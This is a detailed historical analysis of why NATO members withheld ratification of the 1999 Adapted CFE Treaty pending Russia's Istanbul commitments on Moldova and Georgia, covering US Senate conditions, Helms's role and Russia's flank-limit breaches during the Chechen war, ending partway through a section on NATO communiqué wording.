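# NATO's refusal to ratify the Adapted CFE Treaty until Russia met its 1999 Istanbul commitments

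## The 1999 treaty and what Russia promised when it was signed

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft that the two Cold War alliances could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, its thirty parties signed a revised version, the Adapted Treaty. At the same summit, Russia promised to cut its forces in the former Soviet republics of Moldova and Georgia. NATO members then refused to ratify the Adapted Treaty until Russia had made those cuts, but Russia denied that the two matters were linked. The Adapted Treaty never entered into force, and Russia left the original treaty in 2023.

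### The original treaty

Twenty-two states, the members of NATO and of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, signed the original treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, according to CVCE's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990). *Salvaging the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty Regime* (Witkowsky, Garnett and McCausland, 2010) says that NATO wanted the treaty because the Warsaw Pact had more of every main kind of weapon, the Soviet Union held most of them, and a large Soviet army was stationed well forward in East Germany. NATO expected that a war under those conditions would push it towards using nuclear weapons.

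The negotiators set several layers of limits. Each alliance could keep no more than 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters in the treaty area. These five categories are called "treaty-limited equipment" in diplomatic documents. American and Canadian weapons in Europe counted toward the limits. The parties had forty months to reduce their weapons to these totals, according to FAS's *Letter of Transmittal*, which presented the treaty to the US Senate.

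Besides the alliance totals, the treaty capped what any single country could hold, at 13,300 for tanks. Only the Soviet Union came near this cap. The treaty also divided Europe into four nested zones, with the tightest limits in the innermost, which ran from Belgium to Poland and Hungary. Each alliance could keep 7,500 of its 20,000 tanks there. An army could always move tanks outward, but could move them inward only while there was room under the inner cap, which made it hard to mass forces for a surprise attack. Lower caps on ground equipment, called the flank limits, applied at the northern and southern edges of the treaty area.

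Every year each party gave the others a detailed account of its units and their equipment, which inspectors from the other parties could verify on site. The number of inspections a state had to accept equalled 15 per cent of its "objects of verification", roughly the units and sites where it kept treaty-limited equipment. The parties took complaints and ambiguities to the Joint Consultative Group, their standing forum in Vienna.

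By most measures, this worked. Witkowsky and colleagues count some 69,000 destroyed weapons and more than 5,500 inspections by 2010. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, notes that estimates of the weapons eliminated range from 50,000 to over 70,000, depending on the years included.

### Why it needed a revision

The original CFE Treaty tied its limits to alliances, which became a problem when one of them dissolved. The treaty entered into force on 9 November 1992, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, after both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Eight successor states had divided the Soviet allowance among themselves, and the number of parties reached thirty when Czechoslovakia split a few weeks later. Yet the caps still applied to two "groups of States Parties". The official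 British text, FCDO (1993), defines the eastern group by its members' signature of the Treaty of Warsaw, the Pact's founding document, so a country remained in the group even after it left the Pact or the Pact dissolved.

The oddity became acute when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all former Pact members, joined NATO in 1999. Their tanks still counted against the same eastern total as Russia's, so three NATO members had to coordinate changes in their weapons levels with Moscow, as Boese pointed out in *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*. Russia also had reason to dislike the rule, since NATO had gained three armies without using up any of its own allowance.

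Russia also had an older complaint about the flank limits, which had been drawn for the Soviet Union and after 1991 restricted where Russia could put tanks on its own soil. In 1996 the parties eased these limits and agreed to adapt the whole treaty. Formal talks began early in 1997, and the thirty leaders signed the adapted treaty in Istanbul on 19 November 1999, nine years to the day after the original.

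### What the Adapted Treaty changed

The leaders signed an Agreement on Adaptation, a list of amendments to the 1990 treaty. The Adapted Treaty is the 1990 text as it would have read with those amendments in place. The Dutch government published that consolidated version for convenience in its official treaty series, the Tractatenblad, under the title *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa*.

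Two kinds of ceiling replaced the alliance totals and the zones. A *national ceiling* limits what a state may own in the treaty area in each of the five categories. The tank ceilings were 6,350 for Russia, 3,444 for Germany, 1,812 for the United States and 220 for Georgia. Iceland, which has no army, had a ceiling of zero in every category. Governments proposed their own figures, on the understanding that they would show restraint. NATO's nineteen members lowered their combined limits from 89,026 weapons to 79,967. Boese observed that they held only 64,091 at the time, so the new limits reduced their room to build up without requiring them to give up any weapons.

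A *territorial ceiling* limits the ground equipment inside a state's borders, whoever owns it. The gap between this and the national ceiling, which limits the state's own equipment, determines how many foreign forces the state can host. Germany's territorial ceiling for tanks was 4,704, so its allies could keep 1,260 there even if the German army used its whole national ceiling. Poland set both ceilings at 1,730, so allied tanks could stay there permanently only if Poland kept fewer of its own. Twenty countries, including Russia and all three new NATO members, made their ceilings equal. This was one of the new treaty's chief attractions for Russia, because even if NATO expanded eastwards, it could not use the new territory to raise the number of weapons there. A state could raise a ceiling only if another lowered its own by the same amount, and large increases needed everyone's consent.

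NATO still wanted to be able to reinforce its new members, so the treaty allowed temporary deployments above a territorial ceiling. The basic allowance was 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces. In exceptional circumstances, most states outside the old flank zone could host three times as many. Russia's promise to Georgia used the same basic figures.

The Adapted Treaty also strengthened the principle of host-state consent. The original treaty already affirmed that a state may decide whether to host foreign forces. Under the new Article I, a party could have treaty-limited equipment on another's territory only in conformity with international law, the host's explicit consent or a relevant resolution of the United Nations Security Council. The host had to consent in advance, and its consent had to remain in effect. This was probably the treaty's most valuable clause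 for a small state with unwanted Russian tanks on its soil.

The adapted treaty would also allow new states to join, which the original did not. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were not parties to the original treaty, having been Soviet territory in 1990. Under the new Article XVIII, any European member of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosted the Istanbul summit, could apply to join if its land lay between the Atlantic and the Urals. The existing parties would settle the terms by consensus. Inspections would rise from 15 to 20 per cent of a state's objects of verification, and states would have to report the location of their ground equipment every quarter.

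### Thirty signatures, three ratifications

A government that signs a treaty of this kind approves the text but is not yet bound by it. It formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in parliament, and gives a document recording that consent to the treaty's depositary. The government of the Netherlands is the depositary for both CFE treaties. A treaty becomes law between its parties when it enters into force, and each treaty has its own rule for when that happens.

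OSCE's *Istanbul Document 1999* (2000) contains the full text of the Agreement on Adaptation. Under Article 31, the agreement would enter into force ten days after all the states named in its preamble had deposited their ratifications. From then on the treaty would "exist only in its amended form", so a willing majority could not adopt the new caps while the old ones still applied to the rest. Any of the thirty signatories, including Iceland, whose caps were zero, could therefore block the agreement by not ratifying it.

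A treaty that requires ratification by every party can still enter into force. Belarus and Kazakhstan were the last to ratify the original CFE Treaty, on 30 October 1992, and it entered into force ten days later, a little under two years after signature. The parties had begun applying it provisionally that July.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists thirty signatures on 19 November 1999 but only three deposited ratifications: Belarus on 4 October 2000, Kazakhstan on 14 November 2003 and Russia on 6 December 2004. Many accounts count four ratifications because Ukraine approved the agreement domestically. However, Ukraine never deposited its instrument, as both Graef and the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* note, so its approval does not count under Article 31.

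No NATO member ratified the treaty, and neither did Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia or Moldova, which were outside the alliance. Georgia and Moldova had Russian forces on their land, and each could have kept the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it, even if every NATO member had.

### The Istanbul commitments

Russia's promises are in two documents. The first is the declaration that the leaders of all the OSCE states issued at the end of the summit. The second is the CFE Final Act (OSCE, *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty*, 1999), which the thirty treaty parties adopted when they signed the Agreement on Adaptation. Both are politically binding, which means that governments gave their word, but no parliament had to ratify the promises and no one could enforce them as treaty law.

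Most of the fourteen statements annexed to the Final Act have nothing to do with Moldova or Georgia. In several of them central European states offered to lower their ceilings, or not to raise them, and in another Russia promised restraint around Kaliningrad and Pskov, its regions next to Poland and the Baltic states. The promises that later mattered, in order of deadline, were these:

| Promise | Deadline | Document |
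|---|---|---|
| Georgia: reduce Russian equipment to at most 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces | 31 December 2000 | CFE Final Act, Annex 14, point 1 |
| Georgia: remove treaty-limited equipment from the Vaziani and Gudauta bases and the Tbilisi repair facilities | 31 December 2000 | CFE Final Act, Annex 14, point 2 |
| Georgia: complete negotiations (both sides) on how long, and on what terms, the Batumi and Akhalkalaki bases would operate | During 2000 | CFE Final Act, Annex 14, point 5 |
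| Georgia: disband and withdraw the Vaziani and Gudauta bases | 1 July 2001 | CFE Final Act, Annex 14, point 2 |
| Moldova: withdraw or destroy Russian treaty-limited equipment | End of 2001 | CFE Final Act, main text |
| Moldova: complete the withdrawal of Russian forces | End of 2002 | Istanbul Summit Declaration, paragraph 19 |

The earlier Moldovan deadline covered tanks, artillery and the other capped categories of equipment. The later one covered all Russian forces, including soldiers, and appears only in the summit declaration, though the Final Act refers to it. Both documents express the promise indirectly, saying that the assembled states "welcomed" a Russian commitment. This hardly weakens the promise, because Russia was one of those states and adopted both texts. But neither text contains a separate Russian statement on Moldova like the one on Georgia.

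Moldova added its own statement, Annex 13, giving up the right to receive even a temporary deployment and citing its constitution's ban on foreign forces on its territory. Combined with the new rule on host-state consent, this would have made it unlawful for Russia to keep treaty-limited equipment in Moldova without Security Council authorization.

The Georgian text is a joint statement that Russia and Georgia made on 17 November 1999, two days before the treaty signing. Russia promised to reduce its equipment in Georgia to no more than 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces, which is exactly one basic temporary deployment under the Adapted Treaty. By Boese's count, Russia then had 141 tanks, 481 armoured combat vehicles and 166 artillery pieces at four bases in Georgia, so it had to remove 240 of the armoured vehicles and 26 of the artillery pieces. Its tanks were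 already below the limit, although those at Vaziani and Gudauta would have to leave the bases. In point 3 of the statement, Georgia undertook to grant Russia the right to a basic temporary deployment at Batumi and Akhalkalaki, which would provide the consent that the new treaty would require.

In 1999 Russia promised to close two of its four bases in Georgia and to finish talks within a year about the other two, at Batumi and Akhalkalaki. It did not promise to leave Georgia entirely, and the statement set no end date for those two bases. Russia could have met every deadline in the statement and, with Georgia's agreement, still had troops at both bases in 2002.

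Many accounts, including good ones, overstate what Russia promised on Georgia in 1999. Graef, in a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the Istanbul commitments as including a complete withdrawal of Russia's remaining forces and weapons from Georgia and Moldova. The Arms Control Association likewise refers to Russian pledges to withdraw treaty-limited weapons and military forces from both countries. Witkowsky and colleagues describe the Georgian terms correctly when they discuss the summit, but their introduction lists "closure of its military bases in Georgia" among the promises that Russia failed to fulfil. The mistake is easy to make because Russia did agree in 2006 to withdraw from Georgia. Judging whether Russia kept its promises requires distinguishing the 1999 commitments from the 2006 agreement.

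In the Istanbul Final Act, all thirty states, including NATO's members, undertook "to move forward expeditiously to facilitate completion of national ratification procedures". This undertaking had no deadline, unlike Russia's on Georgia and Moldova. When the Russian parliament approved the adapted treaty in 2004, its lower house, the Duma, attached a statement that accused NATO members of inventing pretexts for delay and called on the remaining parliaments to fulfil their governments' undertaking.

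### Linkage

In diplomacy, *linkage* means making progress on one agreement conditional on conduct in another matter. Witkowsky and colleagues write that the NATO allies wanted the Adapted Treaty in force but "linked action on its ratification" to Russia's unfulfilled promises on Moldova and Georgia. For a time the allies also required Russia to respect its new weapons limits, a demand much more closely tied to the treaty's own subject.

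Article 31 does not mention bases in Georgia or troops in Moldova, and NATO governments did not need it to. They could link the agreement to Russia's promises by not ratifying it, and because ratification had to be unanimous, even one of them could have stopped it this way. Russia and NATO never agreed on whether the promises were nonetheless a legal condition of the treaty.

While NATO members withheld ratification, the original treaty's alliance totals, flank limits and 15 per cent inspection quota remained legally binding. The thirty states had expected a delay, and in the Final Act they committed themselves to "full and continued implementation" of the original treaty until the adapted one took effect. NATO members continued to receive Russian data and visit Russian units until Russia stopped implementing the treaty in December 2007. Russia remained a party until its withdrawal took effect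 on 7 November 2023.

NATO's delay in ratifying held up the provisions found only in the Adapted Treaty, some of which mattered a good deal to Moscow. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 with no CFE limits on their own forces or on any allied forces they might host, which the Arms Control Association singles out as a particular Russian grievance. The four countries could not accept limits under the original treaty because it had no accession clause. The Adapted Treaty had one, but it could not take effect until NATO's members ratified the treaty.

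## The US Senate's conditions of 1997

American politicians were demanding that Russia withdraw its troops from Moldova and Georgia well before the Istanbul summit. *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul* (Kühn, 2009), a study written for a peace research institute in Hamburg, traces the link between the CFE Treaty and these withdrawals to the US Congress, where members began to complain about the troops in 1993. Kühn worked through the congressional record of the 1990s and concluded that Congress had made the treaty a "hostage" to its own purposes. The study documents well what Congress did, but it is harder to establish why Congress did it and how far it influenced the negotiators in Vienna.

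### Complaints about Russian troops

Two events in Moscow in late 1993 made politicians in Washington more critical of Russia. The Russian army shelled the parliament on President Yeltsin's behalf, which made some senators fear that Yeltsin now depended on the generals. Russia also published a military doctrine that allowed it to use force in neighbouring former Soviet republics when its security interests were at stake. That November Jesse Helms, a Republican who later chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that Russia's interventions in Moldova, Central Asia and Georgia troubled him. Democrats made similar complaints.

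Congress first pursued the matter through reports, resolutions and threats to cut aid. It required the administration to report on Russian forces in conflicts in five former Soviet republics, including Moldova and Georgia. In October 1994, resolutions in both houses urged Russia to carry out an agreement with Moldova on withdrawing Russian troops. Kühn notes that nobody in Congress had yet mentioned the CFE Treaty in connection with the issue.

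The CFE Treaty became part of the argument because Russia was about to exceed the treaty's flank limits. In a January 1995 speech, Gerald Solomon, a Republican congressman, accused Russia of occupying Moldova, forcing Georgia to submit and trying to "wiggle out" of the treaty.

### The Cohen amendments

Senator William Cohen, a Republican from Maine, was the first to put both Russia's withdrawal from Moldova and its compliance with the CFE Treaty into legislation. In July 1995 he proposed an amendment asking the president to report to Congress on several matters, including whether Russia was keeping its withdrawal agreement with Moldova. That amendment did not reach the final act. In September he attached it to a foreign aid bill and added Russia's compliance with the CFE Treaty and with an OSCE code of military conduct to the report. Another Cohen amendment that month dealt only with the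 flank limits and urged the administration to insist on full compliance. Congress kept both September amendments in the foreign aid act for 1996.

At first the two issues were only loosely linked. The president had to report on Moldova and on the CFE Treaty as separate items on one list, and neither item depended on the other. Kühn suggests that Cohen may have put them together because he feared that Russia's conduct in Moldova endangered the treaty, because he wanted to use the treaty to help Moldova become fully sovereign, or because he wanted to prepare for NATO's enlargement. Kühn concedes that verifying any of these reasons would require further research. Fifteen months later Clinton made Cohen Secretary of Defense. Kühn thinks it "quite likely" that Cohen still had Moldova in mind during the 1999 talks, but cites no document that shows it.

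### Two-thirds of the Senate by 15 May

In May 1996 the thirty parties agreed to the Flank Document, which would ease the flank limits. All thirty had to approve it by 15 December 1996, a deadline later extended to 15 May 1997. This requirement led to a dispute in Washington over who could approve it for the United States.

Article II of the US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the Senate's advice and consent, "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur", as Senator Jon Kyl noted in the Congressional Record (1997). If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. An ordinary law needs only a simple majority in each house, and the Clinton administration submitted the Flank Document to Congress on that basis in August 1996. Helms and another Republican, Bill Roth, replied that the document amended a treaty and so needed two-thirds of the Senate. Government lawyers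 were still defending the simple-majority route in a memorandum of November 1996. Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, later read from it to the Senate.

President Clinton eventually gave way and submitted the agreement to the Senate. In the letter that opens the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), he described the submission as an "accommodation to the desires of the Senate", without conceding the constitutional point. His national security adviser had meanwhile promised that the coming adaptation of the whole treaty would also go to the Senate for consent.

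A president who negotiates a treaty therefore needs the agreement of both the foreign government and two-thirds of the senators, who took no part in the talks and may want things that the foreign government has refused. Senators can also stop a treaty without voting it down. John Kerry, a Democrat on the committee, acknowledged in the debate that the majority party largely controls whether and when the Senate takes up a subject.

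Clinton sent the Flank Document to the Senate on 7 April 1997, ten months after the parties had agreed on it and five weeks before the 15 May deadline for approval. Kühn reads the timing as deliberate pressure on the Senate. If any state missed the deadline, all the parties would "review" the agreement, just as NATO was preparing to invite new members and sign a founding agreement with Russia. Most senators wanted NATO to enlarge and had reason not to disrupt those preparations.

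The administration needed the agreement at least as badly as the Senate did, and it now had no time to bargain. Senator Carl Levin explained in the Congressional Record that a president who cannot accept a Senate condition can generally only refuse to ratify. Levin allowed an exception for conditions that infringe on the president's constitutional powers, but a dispute about that could easily have outlasted the five weeks. RFE/RL reported that Helms had made clear the Senate would not approve the changes unless Clinton agreed to its conditions.

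The deadline also made it harder for Democrats to oppose the parts of the package they disliked. They objected mainly to a condition on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had nothing to do with the flanks. Kerry called that condition "hostage-taking, pure and simple", according to the Congressional Record, but did not try to block the resolution because 15 May was so close. Biden lacked the votes to remove the condition and still get the agreement through in time. Both voted for the whole package on 14 May, and it passed 100 to 0.

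The deadline was less firm than the administration suggested. The parties had already moved it once, and an Azerbaijani official remarked that missing it would not be unusual, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *CFE Treaty*, a news report from that week. Still, the deadline prompted states to act. The depositary's list of approvals, in Overheid.nl's *Final document of the first conference to review the operation*, shows that eleven of the thirty states, including the United States and Russia, approved in the last three days. The Flank Document entered into force on time, but the Adapted Treaty had no such deadline.

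### What the conditions required

The committee's resolution, printed in the Congressional Record of 9 May 1997, made the Senate's consent subject to fourteen conditions "binding upon the President". Conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 related to Russian troops abroad.

In Condition 1, the Senate declared that the Flank Document did not change American policy. That policy was to achieve the immediate and complete withdrawal of Russian forces from every former Soviet state that had not fully agreed to host them. The resolution defined agreement as the result of negotiations free from coercion or intimidation.

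In Condition 2, the Senate found that Russia had forces in some of the treaty's parties without those states' agreement. The committee's report named Moldova. Under the condition, the Secretary of State "should, as a priority matter" open discussions with the states concerned to secure an immediate withdrawal. Before ratifying, the president also had to certify that the United States and its fifteen allies had issued a joint statement that the Flank Document gave no state the right to station or temporarily deploy weapons in another without that state's free consent. They also had to state that the document did not reduce any state's right to its full weapons allowance or let others reallocate that allowance without its consent. The allies had already issued the statement in Vienna on 8 May, and Clinton (1997) certified this on the day of the vote in *Message to the Congress on Conditions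 to the Flank Document*.

Condition 3 grew out of distrust of the administration. During the flank negotiations, American diplomats had given Russia a confidential note about its future talks with its neighbours, in which Russia might ask to deploy weapons temporarily on their soil or to take over part of their weapons quotas. The United States offered to act as an intermediary "for a successful outcome". Under Secretary of State Lynn Davis told the committee that the offer would protect the smaller countries, but Republicans suspected that Washington would press them to accept Russian troops, as Biden explained in the Congressional Record of 14 May. The condition therefore limited American diplomats in such talks to upholding the sovereignty of Moldova, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Georgia, and their right to refuse Russian requests or set terms. Biden found the clarification somewhat "demeaning"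 but supported it.

The text of condition 3 applies only to talks under two paragraphs of the Flank Document and under related side agreements between the United States and Russia. Kühn, however, takes it to cover any future negotiations, including those on the Adapted Treaty.

Condition 5 kept the subject on the Senate's agenda. It declared that the treaty served American interests only if every party strictly complied, and that compliance would be judged by what governments did, whatever their intentions. The Senate expected at least four briefings a year. Each January from 1998, the president had to certify which parties were complying, and the Secretary of State had to report on discussions about Russian withdrawal, plans for further discussions and any measures agreed.

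None of the fourteen conditions stated that the Senate would reject a later treaty if Russian troops stayed where they were. The resolution applied only to the Flank Document and its associated papers. It required the administration to hold discussions on withdrawal and report on them, but set no penalty if the discussions failed. In *Message to the Senate on Conditions to the Flank Document*, Clinton (1997) objected to seven of the conditions, including 2 and 3, as attempts to direct presidential powers, but undertook to carry them out. Kühn calls the fourteen conditions the source of the Istanbul commitments. They certainly helped lead to those commitments, but the threat to withhold consent to the Adapted Treaty came later, from Helms.

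### Helms's letters and the March 1999 decision

For more than a year, the conditions had little effect on the negotiations in Vienna. Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott called for a fixed timetable for withdrawal from Moldova at an OSCE meeting in December 1997, but according to Kühn, the CFE negotiators did not take up the subject.

On 3 February 1999 Helms wrote to Clinton about the approaching end of the talks. He warned that if the United States concluded them without having brokered Russia's withdrawal from Moldova and Georgia, many senators would see a failure in the "principal duty" that the 1997 resolution had assigned to the administration. A treaty that did not address the Senate's concerns could not count on its support. Helms was now demanding a result, while the conditions had required only discussions. But he chaired the committee that would receive the treaty, and 34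 senators could defeat it, so his reading of the conditions mattered more than their wording.

Eight weeks later, on 30 March, the Joint Consultative Group adopted a decision on how to adapt the treaty, the first in the adaptation talks to name Moldova and Georgia. It called for early results in bilateral discussions on "the withdrawal of Russian forces from Moldova" and on the reduction of Russian forces in Georgia. The Istanbul texts kept this distinction between withdrawal and reduction.

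The March decision also set different timing from what NATO later demanded. Russia and its neighbours would carry out the arrangements "at the entry into force of the new Treaty" or by a time that the treaty would specify, so the withdrawals could have coincided with the new caps taking effect. NATO later required the withdrawals before it would ratify.

Kühn thinks Russia probably made this concession because the American delegation pressed harder, but acknowledges that Helms's influence on the delegation cannot be verified. The sequence of events suggests a link but does not prove one. Moldova and Georgia also had seats in the group and their own reasons to press.

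Helms was not satisfied with the decision. In another letter, for which Kühn gives neither a date nor a reference, he described the fourteen conditions as "the yardstick against which the Senate measures any adapted treaty". By November the administration was publicly applying a similar standard. Stephen Sestanovich, the State Department official responsible for the former Soviet states, told Helms's committee two weeks before the summit that the treaty would succeed only if Moldova's and Georgia's negotiations with Russia succeeded.

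### Whose interest was it?

Kühn argues that Congress used the CFE Treaty to advance American interests, which were enlarging NATO in Moldova's case and building an oil pipeline in Georgia's.

The evidence on NATO is that Congress twice listed Moldova as a possible future member. The foreign aid act that contained Cohen's amendments named it among the countries that might qualify, and a 1996 act included it among ten that the United States should help to qualify. Moldova could hardly join while Russian troops occupied part of it, so Kühn concludes that the connection between withdrawal and enlargement is "definitely verifiable". That conclusion is too strong, because two provisions can appear in the same large aid act without one serving the other, and Kühn's own discussion of Cohen treats enlargement as one of three unverified motives. Moldova was also an odd candidate for an alliance, since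 its constitution proclaimed permanent neutrality.

Some senators also feared that the administration was sacrificing other countries' security to enlarge NATO. At the committee's hearing in April 1997, Biden asked officials whether they had sold out the Caucasus "in order to get Poland in". The administration had presented the Flank Document as a step that would help NATO enlarge. If the Senate had cared only about enlargement, it could have approved the document without conditions on Russian troops.

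The pipeline is a poor explanation of how the linkage began, because the speeches cited as evidence came too late. The United States wanted to bring Caspian oil through Georgia to the Turkish coast, avoiding Russia and Iran, and several countries signed an agreement on the route at the Istanbul summit. Kühn quotes members of Congress who wanted the Russian peacekeepers out of Georgia so that such a corridor could work, but they spoke in November 1997 and 1998. Helms had complained about Russian conduct in Georgia in 1993, and condition 3 named the country in May 1997. Kühn also quotes no senator or official who connected the pipeline with the CFE Treaty. The pipeline may still help to explain why Georgia received as much attention as Moldova by 1999.

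The study also states at the outset that it will not discuss Russia's policy towards its neighbours, which was much of what Congress was reacting to. In *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a dissertation that draws heavily on Russian sources, Wilcox (2020) puts that policy at the centre and argues that Russia finally abandoned the treaty to keep its dominance over the former Soviet republics.

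Moldova and Georgia had raised the issue of foreign deployments on their territory a year before the Senate set its conditions, when the thirty states adopted the Flank Document on 31 May 1996. Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997) contains their declarations. Moldova declared that its 1994 withdrawal agreement with Russia, once in force, would contribute to full implementation of the Flank Document, and that its constitution ruled out even temporary foreign deployments. Georgia insisted that any deployment on its territory must result from free negotiation.

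They repeated these points when they approved the document in May 1997. Georgia's parliament added that the coming adaptation of the treaty should satisfy all parties' interests. The Jamestown Foundation reported at the time that Moldova's foreign ministry had told parliament the US Senate's conditions met Moldova's concerns.

Russia attached its own terms in a note of 14 May 1997. It maintained that the Flank Document did not affect Russia's bilateral agreements on stationing troops abroad in the flank zone. It also tied its future restraint on the flanks to limits on the alliances' total forces and on foreign stationing across the treaty area. Poland protested that Russia was bringing "artificial and unfounded linkages" into the adaptation talks, a complaint much like the one Russia later made about NATO.

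Kühn's account is compatible with the two countries' own claim. Host-state consent was already a principle of the original treaty, so Moldova and Georgia were asking for something it already dealt with. Each could also veto a new treaty, but neither was well placed to do so against Russia and the United States together. The confidential note suggests that the American government was at first more interested in settling the flank dispute than in getting Russian troops out. The Senate changed that priority, and the two-thirds rule meant that the threat of an American veto backed the claims of two small states. This is the best-supported part of Kühn's case.

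The study is less convincing on why NATO refused to ratify. The alliance made the withdrawals its sole remaining condition only in 2002, when, by Kühn's own account, Congress was occupied with the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. When Clinton signed the Adapted Treaty in Istanbul, he made sending it to the Senate conditional on Russia first reducing its forces to the new flank limits.

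## Chechnya and the flank limits: a condition that was met

Clinton set this condition because Russia was exceeding its flank limits on the day it signed the Adapted Treaty. The breach began before the war in Chechnya made it much worse. The limits in the 1996 Flank Document took full effect on 31 May 1999. A month later Russia's own data showed too many tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces in the flank zone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Not in Compliance With CFE Flank Limits*.

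In autumn 1999 the Russian army went back into Chechnya, a separatist republic in the North Caucasus where it had fought a war in the mid-1990s. Chechnya lies in the southern part of the flank zone, so any tank Russia brought there from outside the zone counted towards the limits. On 8 October the US State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said Russia was over its limit for armoured vehicles by "many, many hundreds", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Alleges Russian CFE Treaty Violations in Chechnya* (1999). The Adapted Treaty was about to raise that limit from 1,380 to 2,140, and Russia was above both figures. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Admits CFE Violation* (1999) quotes a Russian foreign ministry spokesman's reply that the deployments were of a "temporary and perforce character".

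Russia's breach of the flank limits nearly prevented the signing of the adapted treaty. *Russia*, an RFE/RL report (Eggleston 1999), cited diplomats in Vienna who said the campaign in Chechnya had thrown the signing into doubt. On 1 November Russia promised to return to its limits. On 10 November Republican senators asked Clinton not to sign, as Kühn notes. Russia repeated its promise in the CFE Final Act.

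### What Clinton said

Clinton (1999), in *Statement on the Agreement Modifying the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty*, said on 19 November that he had signed the agreement despite the breach because it was in America's interest to sign at once and "lock in the commitment of other nations to its terms". But he would submit it to the Senate only "when Russian forces have in fact been reduced to the flank levels" of the Adapted Treaty.

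Clinton named Moldova and Georgia in the statement only as countries that would benefit from the stronger rule on host-state consent, and he did not mention Russia's promises to withdraw from them as a condition. His test was therefore narrower than the one Senator Helms had been applying since the Senate's 1997 conditions. Clinton said he would not submit the treaty until Russia met the limits, but he did not promise to submit it as soon as Russia did. Moscow could reasonably have taken the one condition he named as the only one, although he had not ruled out others.

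Clinton never had to act on the statement. When he left office in January 2001, Russia was still several hundred armoured vehicles over the limit in the flank zone.

### Back under the limits

Lachowski (2002), in *Conventional arms control*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, sets Russia's holdings in the flank zone against the limits of the Adapted Treaty:

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
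|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Treaty limit | 1,300 | 2,140 | 1,680 |
| October 1999 | 1,493 | 3,534 | 1,985 |
| July 2000 | 1,442 | 3,017 | 1,857 |
| November 2000 | 1,327 | 2,790 | 1,746 |
| May 2001 | 1,304 | 2,246 | 1,609 |
| January 2002 | 1,294 | 2,044 | 1,557 |

Armoured vehicles were the main problem. In October 1999 Russia had 1,394 too many, almost six times what a basic temporary deployment would allow.

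Russia at first gave no date for correcting this. On 3 March 2000 it told the Joint Consultative Group that it would meet the limits as the situation in Chechnya stabilised, and Vladimir Putin later reaffirmed the pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Pledges CFE Compliance* (2000). In January 2001 Putin announced that the army would keep only a division of 15,000 men in Chechnya, alongside 7,000 internal security troops. He halted the withdrawal in early May because fighting continued, but by the end of that month Russia was only about 100 armoured vehicles over the limit. On 18 December 2001 it announced that it had made the necessary reductions.

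Russia had promised to meet the limits of the Adapted Treaty, which were not yet law. It still had 664 more armoured vehicles than the original treaty allowed. NATO members had not ratified the Adapted Treaty, but their governments judged Russia by its more generous limits, as Clinton had done in Istanbul. Dunay, in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not*, observes that the parties had accepted the new rules in practice.

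### Counting tanks in a war zone

Russia supplied the figures for January 2002, and other parties asked to check them through several on-site inspections in the area. In Chechnya the numbers changed with the fighting, and no one could guarantee an inspector's safety. Dunay, writing about a year after the announcement, reported that Russia had allowed none of the inspections. He added that the countries volunteering to inspect Chechnya were better off not going.

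Inspectors could still visit other parts of Russia, where NATO states carried out more than 20 inspections in the first half of 2002 (Lachowski 2003, *Conventional arms control in Europe*). These inspections could show whether Russia's declarations were generally accurate, but not how much equipment was in Chechnya. Russia's declared total was only six tanks below the limit, so seven undeclared tanks would have put it back in breach.

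At their May 2002 meeting in Reykjavik, NATO's foreign ministers welcomed Russia's declaration but asked for help to "verify this claim as soon as possible" (NATO, *Final Communiqué*, 2002). In July the allies told Russia that they accepted the declaration. *NATO Accepts Russian CFE Compliance, But Wants More* (Boese, 2002) reports that they still had some uncertainties but had found no evidence that Russia was over the limits.

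That was less proof than the allies had earlier demanded. At a review conference in Vienna in 2001, the American representative had insisted that Russia remove the excess in a way its partners could "readily understand and verify". By the summer of 2002 NATO was satisfied with finding no violation, although it had not been able to inspect Chechnya, where a violation was most likely. This was probably the best evidence available while the war continued. Dunay also concluded that the lack of inspections in Chechnya should not delay ratification, though he warned that Russia might not stay within the limits. After Chechen militants took hostages in Moscow that autumn, the Russian defence minister announced a larger operation in Chechnya, and Putin immediately denied that the war would escalate.

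### NATO's wording, 1999 to 2002

While Russia was reducing its forces in the flank zone, NATO made small changes to how it described the requirements for ratification. In diplomatic texts of this kind, such changes were probably deliberate.

In December 1999, two weeks after the summit, NATO's defence ministers dealt with the withdrawals and the flank limits separately. They welcomed Russia's agreements with Georgia and Moldova as "important political commitments". On the flank limits, they set a condition about the treaty's numerical limits: the Adapted Treaty could enter into force only in the context of "compliance by all States Parties with the Treaty's limitations", according to NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1999). The foreign ministers repeated the passage almost word for word in their own *Final Communiqué* (1999) on 15 December.

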